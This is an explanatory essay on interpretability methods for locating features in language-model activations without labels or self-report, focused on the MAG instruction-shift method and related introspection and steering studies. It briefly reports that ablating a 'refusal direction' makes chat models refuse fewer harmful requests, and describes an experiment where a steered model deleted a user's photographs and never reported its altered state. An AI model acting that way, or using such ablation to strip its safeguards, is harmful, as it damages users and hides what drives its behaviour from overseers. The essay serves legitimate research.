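# Identifying internal features of language models without self-report or labelled data

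## Features, activations, and what counts as a label or a self-report

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Between input and output, it computes with long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers track properties of the text or the task, such as whether a sentence is in French, a request looks malicious, or an object belongs in a desert. Interpretability researchers try to find out what such networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Many of their methods for locating a property start with examples that people have sorted by hand. Others look for the pattern without sorted examples and without asking the model about its internals. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) do this in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* by running a model on the same inputs with and without an added instruction and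 studying the difference.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps one vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, also brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can carry facts about the whole sentence. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the vector at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of its token, and multiplying the vector at the last layer by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token that could come next.

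An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 6,400 activations. A researcher rarely needs all of them, and the layer and position at which one is recorded is called the readout point. LeVi and colleagues use the final layer at the last token, where the model has processed the whole input and is about to begin its answer. The choice of layer matters, since readouts from roughly the first third of the network were mostly noise in the Claude study.

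### Directions

Most of the arithmetic in this field needs only an activation h and a direction v, which is a second vector with the same number of entries. Projecting h onto v means taking the dot product h · v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Multiplying h and v̂ entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how far h points along v. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of h and v by both their lengths, (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖), so it compares only their orientation. It ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same).

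Researchers usually compute a direction as a difference of means, subtracting the average activation over one group of inputs from the average over another. Lindsey (2026) used a variant in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the mean activation for the same request with other words in place of "bread".

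We can use a direction v to change a model's activations as well as to read them. Steering adds the direction to an activation h during a run, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of h along v, h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂, and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged.

This example uses two dimensions instead of thousands, with activation h = (3, 1) and unit direction v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto v̂ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the cosine is 2.6 / √10, about 0.82. Ablating v̂ from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection is zero. Steering h along v̂ with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the projection to 4.6.

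### Three claims about a feature

A feature is a property that the model represents internally and that its later computation can use. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, so that the projection of an activation onto it measures how strongly the property is present. They use different kinds of evidence to attribute features to models, and this evidence can support three distinct claims: that the property can be decoded from the activations, that changing its representation changes the model's behaviour, and that the model uses it on ordinary inputs without intervention.

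Decoding is the easiest to show. It requires training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations, and testing it on held-out examples. Rubin and colleagues show how little a probe's success can mean. They gave the model nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and trained a probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the last token. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance for nine sentences. A probe even beat chance on an untrained network (37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels), because the architecture alone had spread a trace of the change to later positions.

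*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses a stricter test. The same probe must still work, without retraining, when the parts of the input that the property depends on are changed. This rules out some accidental correlations, but a probe can pass even if the model doesn't use the signal it detects.

Testing whether a feature affects a model's behaviour requires changing the feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe that separates true from false statements into smaller features, then removed some of them during runs. The features most aligned with the probe were not the ones that affected behaviour most. Removing features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how they activate flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features most aligned with the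 probe.

A successful intervention doesn't show that a model normally uses a direction, because adding any large enough vector will have some effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, cites a proof that steering moves activations out of the set that prompts can produce. Removing a direction on ordinary inputs is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention the earlier finding that ablating a single "refusal direction" makes chat models refuse fewer harmful requests and leaves their general abilities intact. But an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the ablated component, because other parts of the network can compensate for it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) gives this "Hydra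 effect" as a reason for caution.

A space of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but models appear to represent many more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, is that models fit in the extra properties by using directions that overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once. For example, three directions can lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is active, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so it is easy to identify. If two are active together, each scores only 0.5. As a result of this overlap, a single coordinate usually mixes several properties, and the score along any direction contains some interference from its neighbours. The hypothesis is useful but not settled. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's researchers write that it "still isn't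 that tested", and they find it plausible that some features fill higher-dimensional surfaces instead of single directions.

### Why do without labels

A label is a person's statement that an example has or lacks a property, such as that a prompt is malicious or a review is positive. Labels make the search easy, since one can subtract one group's mean activation from the other's, or train a probe. But they also limit the search to properties that people have chosen in advance. LeVi and colleagues object that labelled examples may carry the biases of the people who defined the concept, and that the model may classify the examples differently. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether each of about 1,800 prompts was malicious or a prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). Its answers disagreed with the datasets' labels on 951 prompts, and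 those of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it disagreed on 979. Many of those answers were no doubt wrong, but a direction built from the labels captures the datasets' notion of malice, which differs from the one the models' answers followed.

The other difficulty is that nobody can label examples of a trait that nobody has noticed. A probe for a habit that a model picked up in training would need examples with and without it, which people can collect only if they already suspect the habit exists.

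### Why do without self-report

A self-report is a model's own statement about its internal state. Asking for one would be simpler than identifying features by other means, but experiments have given mixed results on whether self-reports can be trusted.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. They trained two models on a record of the first model's behaviour, then asked both about its hypothetical behaviour on new tasks, e.g. what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. When the roles were swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. This suggests that a model has access to something the record does not contain. The advantage disappeared for sycophancy, where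 the other model did slightly better (76.5% against 74.5%), and on properties of long answers the models did no better than always guessing the most common response. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such a gap may reflect inherent differences between the two models rather than introspection.

Later work has mostly been less favourable to the idea that models have privileged access to themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour better than the other model did from the same record (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19). *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does report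 privileged access in frontier models, though the ability did not transfer easily between models or tasks.

Lindsey tested whether a model can describe an internal state, rather than only predict its own behaviour, by putting a known state into the model and checking its report against that state. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On some trials, Lindsey steers the model with the direction for one of 50 words. Another model judges the replies, and a reply succeeds only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and claims a detection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models tested and did best, so 20% should not be taken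 as a limit for their successors. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the colourful details in a successful report may be invented.

Two studies have replicated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The model could apparently detect that something had been injected without being able to tell what it was. Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B. The base model, before any chat training, raised false alarms about as often as it made true detections, and experiments on a second model traced the ability to detect injections to preference training (training on pairs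 of better and worse answers). Part of the failure to report injections seems to come from a trained habit of denial. At a low steering strength, the finished Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. When the researchers ablated the refusal direction, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

Researchers dispute how much even the successful results show. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that a general shift towards "yes" explained all of the apparent yes/no detection in their tests. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these as injections too, and they still could not distinguish the two cases when the researchers offered "manipulated prompt"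 as a separate answer. Results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% under a plain question, while other prompts brought accuracy up to 84%.

The clearest negative results come from Ferrara. Across eight open models and more than 78,000 measurements, Ferrara found that reports separated real interventions from sham ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes on the same activations reached 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models with calibrated interventions. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, then turned to a direction that earlier work had derived from descriptions of pain. A probe at the point of report told injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The direction changed behaviour as well: given the choice between deleting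 a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under pain and 16% to 29% under sadness. Asked what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials. So a state can be decodable and consequential and still go unreported. (Whether the model uses the direction when nobody injects it is a separate matter, which this experiment leaves open.)

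*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a partial explanation. The study split each concept's direction into a part built from words the model is disposed to produce and a remainder. The word-like part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping one concept for another along that part put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps along the remainder. This suggests that most of what a model represents about a concept has little effect on what it reports.

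Models sometimes identify injected states accurately. In Rubin and colleagues' trials, the finished OLMo 3 32B base model named the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when the change came at the first layer, and 37.7% when it came at layer 6. But in all the injection experiments, researchers could check the model's report only because they had put the state there themselves. With an unknown feature, they have no known answer to check against, so they can't tell whether a "no" is trained denial or a "yes" comes from a leading question.

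### Judgements about inputs, and where people still come in

None of this counts against a model's ordinary answers. The question "Is this review positive?" is about the review, unlike "Do you notice an injected thought?", which is about the model. Singh and colleagues point out that sentiment analysis also reads out hidden states, but nobody considers it introspection.

LeVi and colleagues rely on the model's judgements about inputs. They put an instruction Q, such as "Can this object be found in the desert?", before an input p and compare two next-token probabilities. The model's verdict is yes if P(yes | Q, p) is greater than P(no | Q, p), and no otherwise. The verdict may be wrong about the object, but it always records which answer the model gives the higher probability, because that comparison defines it. A self-report, by contrast, describes a state that exists apart from the description,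 so it can be wrong about that state.

A method that uses no labels can still depend on a human hypothesis. If it starts from a question, it can show how a model represents the answer, but it will not find a property that nobody thought to ask about unless that property happens to correlate with the one in the question. Human information can enter at several points, and a method that avoids it at one point may depend heavily on it at another.

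| Point of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice of concept | LeVi and colleagues decide to ask about deserts, oceans and malicious prompts. |
| Wording of prompts | In *Latent Introspection*, a change of prompt turns near-silence into 84% accuracy. |
| Labels on examples | A truth probe needs statements that someone has marked true or false. |
| The model's own answers | Model verdicts sort the inputs into groups; the model learned what "malicious" means from human text. |
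| Another model's judgement | Lindsey has a second Claude model decide which replies count as detections. |
| Training corpus | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages over a thousand sampled prompts and assigns one direction to each vocabulary token, so a concept without a one-token name gets none of its own. |

The choice of inputs is easy to overlook because it looks like routine data collection. For their concept experiments, LeVi and colleagues used 80 objects: 20 from the desert, 20 from the ocean and 40 neutral ones. When they compute a direction, they sort the objects by the model's answers rather than by these groupings. But whoever chose the objects had already built in the contrast that the question is about.

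## Subtracting the activation without an instruction from the activation with it

LeVi and colleagues call their method Mining via Activation Geometry (MAG). It starts with an instruction Q, such as "Is it found in the desert? Object:", and a list of inputs p, such as "camel" and "piano". The researcher runs the model on each input twice, once on its own and once with Q in front of it, and records the activation at the same readout point both times. If m(x) is the activation on a text x, and Q‖p is Q followed by p, the instruction shift for that input is

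Δ(p) = m(Q‖p) − m(p).

Averaging over all n inputs gives the mean shift,

v = (1/n) Σ Δ(p),

which needs neither labels nor answers from the model. The verdict contrast does need answers. The researcher sorts the inputs by the model verdict and subtracts one group's mean from the other's:

u = (mean of Δ(p) over the yes inputs) − (mean of Δ(p) over the no inputs).

One can also take this contrast over other vectors, such as the instructed activations m(Q‖p), and the result will be a different direction.

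The two readings are comparable only if they are taken at similar tokens. LeVi and colleagues wrap every text in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so both readings are taken at the marker that opens the model's reply, whatever word the input ends with. Without a template, the last tokens can differ. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared bare statements, which end in a full stop, with the same statements inside a question that ends in "Answer:". They repeated the comparison with a full stop in place of the colon to check that the punctuation had not produced their result.

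The position of the instruction also matters, because the activations on each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An instruction placed before the input can change the activations on every word of the input, while one placed after it changes only the activations at later positions.

For their questions about objects, LeVi and colleagues record activations under the question alone, but they take the verdicts from yes and no answers to a version that begins "Answer in yes or no only". The two prompts probably give the same answer for most objects, but the definition of the verdict assumes a single prompt.

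### A worked example

Suppose activations have only three coordinates, which stand for question format, "animal" and "desert".

| Text | Question format | Animal | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q alone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| camel | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Q‖camel | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| piano | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Q‖piano | 4 | −1 | −2 |

The instruction shift is (4, 0, 3) for the camel and (4, 0, −2) for the piano, so the mean shift is (4, 0, 0.5). The mean shift is almost entirely along the question-format axis because both objects moved by 4 along it, while their movements along the desert axis, +3 and −2, nearly cancelled.

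The model answers yes for the camel and no for the piano, so the verdict contrast of the shifts is (4, 0, 3) − (4, 0, −2) = (0, 0, 5), which is nonzero only in the "desert" coordinate. The format cancels because it is the same for both objects. "Animal" already cancelled in the shifts, because each object has the same animal coordinate with and without the question.

The same contrast on the instructed activations is (4, 2, 3.5) − (4, −1, −2) = (0, 3, 5.5), which mixes "desert" with "animal". This would cause errors on new objects. A dolphin at (4, 2, −2) has the same desert coordinate as the piano, but its projection onto this direction is −0.8, compared with −2.2 for the piano, only because the dolphin is an animal.

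The contrast of the shifts equals the contrast of the instructed activations minus the contrast of the uninstructed ones, here (0, 3, 5.5) − (0, 3, 0.5). The subtraction therefore removes a confound only if the confound is equally strong with and without the instruction. If the question also made the model represent "animal" more strongly for the camel, that increase would remain in the direction.

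The subtraction can also remove too much. The camel's activation had a desert coordinate of 0.5 without the instruction, and the shift excludes that part. If a model fully represented a property without the instruction, the shift would contain almost none of it. The shift therefore measures what the instruction adds, which may be less than what the model represents.

When the instruction is about format, the researcher wants a mean shift that represents format. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) computed mean shifts for instructions such as "Format the output as JSON", and the JSON vector most favoured the tokens for an opening brace and "json". For a question like the desert one, the verdict contrast is more useful. In LeVi and colleagues' steering tests, it changed yes/no answers far more often than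 the mean shift did.

### What the shift mixes together

LeVi and colleagues list four mechanisms that contribute to the shift. They are easiest to see from the last token, where the readout happens. An attention head there computes a weighted average of vectors from its own position and all earlier ones, with weights that sum to 1.

- **Information from the instruction's tokens.** With Q in front, some of the vectors in the average come from Q itself, so the word "desert" can leave a trace at the readout even if the input has nothing to do with deserts.
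- **Redirected attention.** Q's tokens take weight away from the input's tokens, and they can change which words of the input the head favours. A head that weighs all tokens equally would give each token of a two-token text a weight of 1/2, but only 1/10 after eight more tokens arrive in front.
- **Nonlinear layers.** Between attention steps, the vector passes through layers whose output isn't proportional to their input. The same addition from Q can therefore have different effects on a camel and a piano.
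- **Later interactions.** Attention heads further up read the altered vectors and respond to them, which compounds the earlier changes.

Subtraction gives the sum of these effects and can't separate them. The effect of the instruction's own words probably varies least across inputs, so it likely makes up much of the mean shift.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how much of the change in activations is the same for every input. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two different prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". They then fitted increasingly flexible maps from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second, and tested the maps on held-out examples. The simplest map adds the same vector, the mean shift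 between the prompts, to every activation. The next also allows rotation and uniform scaling, the one after that scales each axis separately, the next allows any linear mixing of coordinates (an affine map), and the last is a nonlinear function.

The constant vector explained the largest share of the change, and linear mixing added the next largest share. This order held for all six types of prompt pair, including those that began with an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?". The total change, measured as a normalised squared distance, grew with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. This favours reading activations from a late layer if the aim is to capture the instruction's largest effect.

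Adding a constant vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so stories that the model had grouped by topic can't regroup by emotion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activation under the first prompt with its mapped version and let the model continue. Adding the constant vector still shifted the answers towards the second prompt's task, but more flexible maps did better, and the affine map was the first to nearly recover the second prompt's arrangement of the inputs.

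Let Δ(p) be the activation on input p with the instruction minus the activation without it. We can write this shift as Δ(p) = v + r(p), where v is the mean shift over all inputs and r(p) is the part specific to p, which averages to zero. Averaging the shifts therefore keeps v and discards r(p). The verdict contrast, which is the difference between the mean shifts of the yes and no groups, cancels v and keeps the difference in mean r(p) between the groups. This difference is only one direction, so it misses any regrouping of inputs that doesn't line up with the verdict.

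### The eight operators

LeVi and colleagues define eight "operators" that each turn an input into one vector. In the table, ∅ is the chat template with no text in it, y(p) is the model's verdict as a word ("yes" or "no"), and E is a fixed preamble of examples.

| Operator | Vector | Camel in the worked example | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | m(p) | (0, 2, 0.5) | The input alone |
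| Prefixed | m(Q‖p) | (4, 2, 3.5) | The input under the instruction |
| Answered | m(Q‖p‖y(p)) | – | The same, after the model's answer |
| QuestionDelta | m(Q‖p) − m(Q) | (0, 2, 3.5) | What the input adds to the instruction |
| InputDelta | m(Q‖p) − m(p) | (4, 0, 3) | What the instruction adds to the input |
| Interaction | m(Q‖p) − m(Q) − m(p) + m(∅) | (0, 0, 3) | What remains after removing both |
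| Verdict | m(y(p)) | – | The answer word alone |
| FewShot | m(E‖Q‖p) | – | The instructed input after examples |

InputDelta is the instruction shift. Interaction follows the logic of an experiment that tests two treatments separately and together. If the instruction and the input each added a fixed amount to the activation, Interaction would be zero for every input. In the example, it is (0, 0, 3) for the camel and (0, 0, −2) for the piano, so it isolates the judgement about deserts.

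However, Interaction differs from InputDelta only by a constant:

Interaction(p) = InputDelta(p) − [m(Q) − m(∅)].

The bracket does not depend on p, and in the example it is (4, 0, 0) for both objects. QuestionDelta likewise equals Prefixed minus the constant m(Q). Subtracting one group's mean from another's cancels any constant, so InputDelta and Interaction have the same verdict contrast, and so do Prefixed and QuestionDelta. The eight operators therefore give at most six different contrast directions.

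The constant should also make no difference to some of the measures that LeVi and colleagues use. In one experiment they predict which of six candidate datasets would most improve a classifier on a target dataset. They score each candidate by how similar its vectors are to the target's, and one of their measures is the Euclidean distance between the two datasets' centroids (average vectors). Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the centroids under InputDelta and c the constant. Under Interaction, the distance is

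‖(μ₁ − c) − (μ₂ − c)‖ = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖,

which is the same as before. The two operators should therefore rank the candidates identically and have the same correlation with the actual benefit.

The published correlations over the same 300 comparisons are 0.36 for InputDelta and −0.03 for Interaction. A kernel-based distance (MMD), which also ignores a shared offset, gives similar correlations of 0.34 and −0.04. Prefixed and QuestionDelta should agree for the same reason, and their correlations for Euclidean distance are nearly equal, at 0.28 and 0.27. Cosine similarity does depend on the offset, so the gap between InputDelta and Interaction on that measure (0.37 and −0.03) could be real.

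The appendix notes that Interaction scores near zero on average and is useful only in combination with other operators, but it doesn't explain why. Verdict has a similar problem. It can take only two values, the vector for "yes" and the vector for "no". Every prompt that the model judges malicious gets the same vector, whatever the dataset, so the cosine between any two datasets' malicious centroids is always 1 and can't rank anything. The paper nevertheless reports a correlation of 0.18 for this measure.

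The most likely explanation is that the code differs slightly from the printed formulas. For example, the equality would fail if the code scaled each vector to length 1 before measuring distances, or if m(∅) varied between inputs, but the paper mentions neither. Until someone resolves this, Interaction's low scores are not good evidence that the relation between instruction and input is uninformative, because Interaction, as defined in the paper, differs from InputDelta only by a constant.

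### Earlier contrast vectors

Subtracting one representation from another is an older idea than large language models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, trace it to analogies computed from word vectors, and to image models in which moving along one direction produced smiles. Their method, activation addition, uses a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference to the activations on other prompts. They also subtracted the activations on a blank prompt from those on "weddings". Adding this difference at the best layer made GPT-2-XL write about weddings in more than 90% of its completions, up from about 2%.

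*Representation Engineering* (2023) extended this to sets of inputs, typically between 5 and 128, and mostly without labels. To study a behaviour, it ran each input under an experimental prompt and a reference prompt, such as one asking for honesty and one asking for dishonesty. It calls the difference in activations on a single input a "contrast vector". To get one direction from many differences, it used principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most.

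Before applying PCA, *Representation Engineering* reversed the sign of every second difference. Without the reversal, PCA would subtract the mean shift and use only the variation between inputs. For the camel and piano shifts, it would return the desert axis, whereas with the reversal it returns the mean shift, (4, 0, 0.5). The reversal suits pairs of opposite prompts, where the format has already cancelled and the researcher wants the average difference.

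*Representation Engineering* also gives some evidence of how much information averaging discards. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 31.0%. Adding one fixed honesty direction raised this to 34.1%, while adding the contrast vector for each input raised it to 47.9%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 35.9%, 42.4% and 54.0%. Using the contrast vector takes more than three times the computation, because the model must run under both prompts for every new input.

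*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) returned to a plain average but used much more closely matched pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question followed by "A" in one prompt and "B" in the other, where one letter stood for a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other for its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues took the difference between the two activations at the letter and averaged it over the dataset. Everything before the letter is identical within a pair, so it cancels, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise. The letter itself doesn't cancel within a pair, and averaging removes its effect only if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. They found that activations always separated by letter, but began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the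 layers.

People have to decide which answer in these pairs shows the behaviour. Matched pairs are still the standard method, though software can now write them. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), for example, steers a model from "treasury" to "bank" by asking it to guess a word from two lists of clues. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", so the difference comes from clues that fit only one of the words, such as "teller" and "bonds". Stolfo and colleagues replaced the opposite prompt with the same request without its instruction. MAG keeps that baseline, but it uses a question as the instruction and sorts the inputs by the model's answers.

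### Choosing what to subtract

The mean shift depends as much on the baseline as on the instruction. The main baselines are the activation under no instruction, under a neutral instruction of the same length, and under the opposite instruction.

| Baseline | What it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The input as the model represents it unprompted | Added length, instruction format, topic and judgement |
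| Neutral instruction of equal length | The input, the added length and the common effects of being instructed | Topic and judgement, minus the neutral instruction's own content |
| Opposite instruction | The input and everything the two instructions share, usually including the topic | Whatever differs between the two instructions |

When the baseline is simply no instruction, the difference in activations can include a lot besides the feature of interest. Poulis and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements, with and without a question such as "Is the following correct?" in front. For simple facts about cities, the probe directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in some layers, while the directions for differently worded questions were closely aligned. The presence of a question therefore mattered much more than its wording. But all of the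 questions were about whether a statement was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from judging truth and how much from being asked anything at all.

A neutral instruction helps to separate the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of having any instruction at all. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't in the data with a placeholder of roughly equal length. The placeholder only asked the model to consider both groups and answer clearly in the right format. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into entries from a learned dictionary, the paper found that both texts changed features related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased features related to analysis and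 causal reasoning. Subtracting the placeholder's activation would therefore remove at least some of the changes related to structure and instructions and keep most of those related to analysis and causal reasoning.

No baseline instruction is completely neutral. If the baseline is a question about the capital of France, the difference will include a negative "France" component. One remedy is to average over many baselines, as Lindsey does to find the "bread" direction. The shared wording of the prompts cancels, and the meanings of the individual baseline words largely average out. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) finds concept directions the same way, then measures how much an instruction to "think about" a concept raises the projection onto its direction. For that measurement, the baseline is a prompt without an instruction. The resulting change in format is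 less of a problem here because the direction is already fixed, so the change affects the result only if it lies along that direction.

Opposite instructions give the most closely matched comparison. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) gives models scores based on activations and tells them to push the scores up or down. It first compares sessions that use real scores with sessions that use random ones. But real and random scores differ in other ways too, so a gap between the sessions doesn't prove control. It therefore subtracts the effect under "minimise" from the effect under "maximise", which cancels any effect of real feedback that is the same under both goals. Subtracting opposite instructions also removes any real effect they have in common. For instance, an honest and a dishonest prompt might both make a model represent the truth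 of a statement more strongly, and the difference between their activations would not show this shared increase.

Opposites are harder to use with questions, because reversing a question reverses the answer without necessarily changing the concept. MAG's readout point comes just before the answer, where inputs that the model will answer "yes" to should differ from the rest along a direction that favours "yes" over "no", whatever the question was about. The verdict contrast for the desert question could therefore be partly "desert" and partly "yes", since all four of LeVi and colleagues' instructions pair "yes" with the concept.

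A reversed question, such as "Is it absent from the desert?", could separate the "desert" part from the "yes" part. The researcher would subtract the piano's shift from the camel's under each wording. The "desert" part should have the same sign both times, since a camel belongs in the desert under either wording, while the "yes" part should change sign. Adding the two results would then keep "desert" and cancel "yes", and subtracting one from the other would do the reverse.

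## What these differences predict and what they control

The main difficulty in interpreting the MAG experiments is that the verdict contrast may mostly be a direction for "yes", which could predict and change a model's answers without having anything to do with deserts or malicious prompts. LeVi and colleagues ran the experiments mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and used the larger Qwen-2.5-32B as a stress test. Besides the 80 objects, they used about 100 prompts from each of 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks or harmful requests, five contain only harmless text such as company emails, and seven are mixed. The researchers asked the models whether a prompt was malicious or a prompt injection, and whether an object belonged in the desert, in the ocean, or in a short story about a man called Bob.

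### Predicting the model's answers

For each instruction, LeVi and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's verdict from one vector per input. They trained on all but one of the 18 prompt datasets, or all but one of the 80 objects, and tested on the one left out. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" input above a random "no" input (guessing would give 0.5).

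| Question | Model | Yes / no verdicts | Input alone | Input with instruction | Instruction shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Llama | 568 / 1,200 | 0.564 | 0.602 | 0.558 |
| Prompt injection | Gemma | 660 / 1,132 | 0.615 | 0.657 | 0.599 |
| Desert | Llama | 25 / 55 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| Desert | Gemma | 26 / 54 | 0.861 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Ocean | Llama | 22 / 58 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
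| Ocean | Gemma | 26 / 54 | 0.879 | 0.972 | 0.983 |
| Bob | Llama | 8 / 72 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Bob | Gemma | 13 / 67 | 0.936 | 0.921 | 0.943 |

The instruction shift did better than the input alone on every object question, but worse on prompt injection. On prompt injection, the best vector was the activation with the instruction, which did about four points better than the input alone. Even so, the probe was right 65.3% of the time, less often than if it had always guessed "no". That would have been right 67.9% of the time, because Llama answered "no" for 1,200 of 1,768 prompts.

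The object questions start from a higher baseline because the word alone carries a lot of information. A probe can learn that camels and cactuses belong together without any question about deserts. Llama's gain on the desert question could be chance, because with so few objects an area near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04. Gemma's gains of about ten points on desert and ocean are more convincing. Qwen also improved on both, from 0.930 to 1.000 on desert and from 0.837 to 0.989 on ocean. Qwen's other results are weak evidence, because it answered "yes" to only two objects for Bob and classified only 15 of 1,800 prompts as malicious.

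LeVi and colleagues then checked whether the probes had learned the model's judgement or the datasets' labels. On prompts where the two disagreed, the probes matched the model's judgement 69.3% of the time for Llama and 73.7% for Gemma. We would expect this from probes trained on the model's answers, but part of it may come from a general tendency to predict "no". Across all prompts, Llama's probe matched about 75% of the model's "no" answers but only 39% of its "yes" answers. If most of the disagreements were prompts that people had labelled malicious and Llama had called harmless, that tendency alone would produce a figure near 70%. LeVi and colleagues give one percentage for both kinds of disagreement, so we can't tell whether this explains the result.

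### Reproducing the effect of an instruction

They also tested how well one vector reproduces what an instruction does. They added the mean shift v to the final-layer activation without the instruction, and measured how far the result was from the activation with it:

ε = mean ‖Δ(p) − v‖ / mean ‖Δ(p)‖.

An error ε of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means that adding v is no better than adding nothing. On Llama, ε was 0.69 for Bob, 0.82 for the ocean, 0.83 for the desert and 0.97 for prompt injection. On Gemma, it was 0.59, 0.63, 0.64 and 0.90, in the same order.

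LeVi and colleagues take errors below 1 as evidence that a single direction captures the shift. But averaging makes such errors almost inevitable, because

mean ‖Δ(p) − v‖² = mean ‖Δ(p)‖² − ‖v‖².

Subtracting the mean can therefore never increase the average squared length, whatever the shifts represent. The size of ε is more informative because, if the shifts have similar lengths, 1 − ε² is roughly the share of their squared length that v accounts for. That share is about 31% for the desert question on Llama and 59% on Gemma, but only 6% for prompt injection on Llama. The low share for prompt injection may have more to do with the inputs than with malice, because the prompts range from one-line requests to emails, while the objects are all a word or two.

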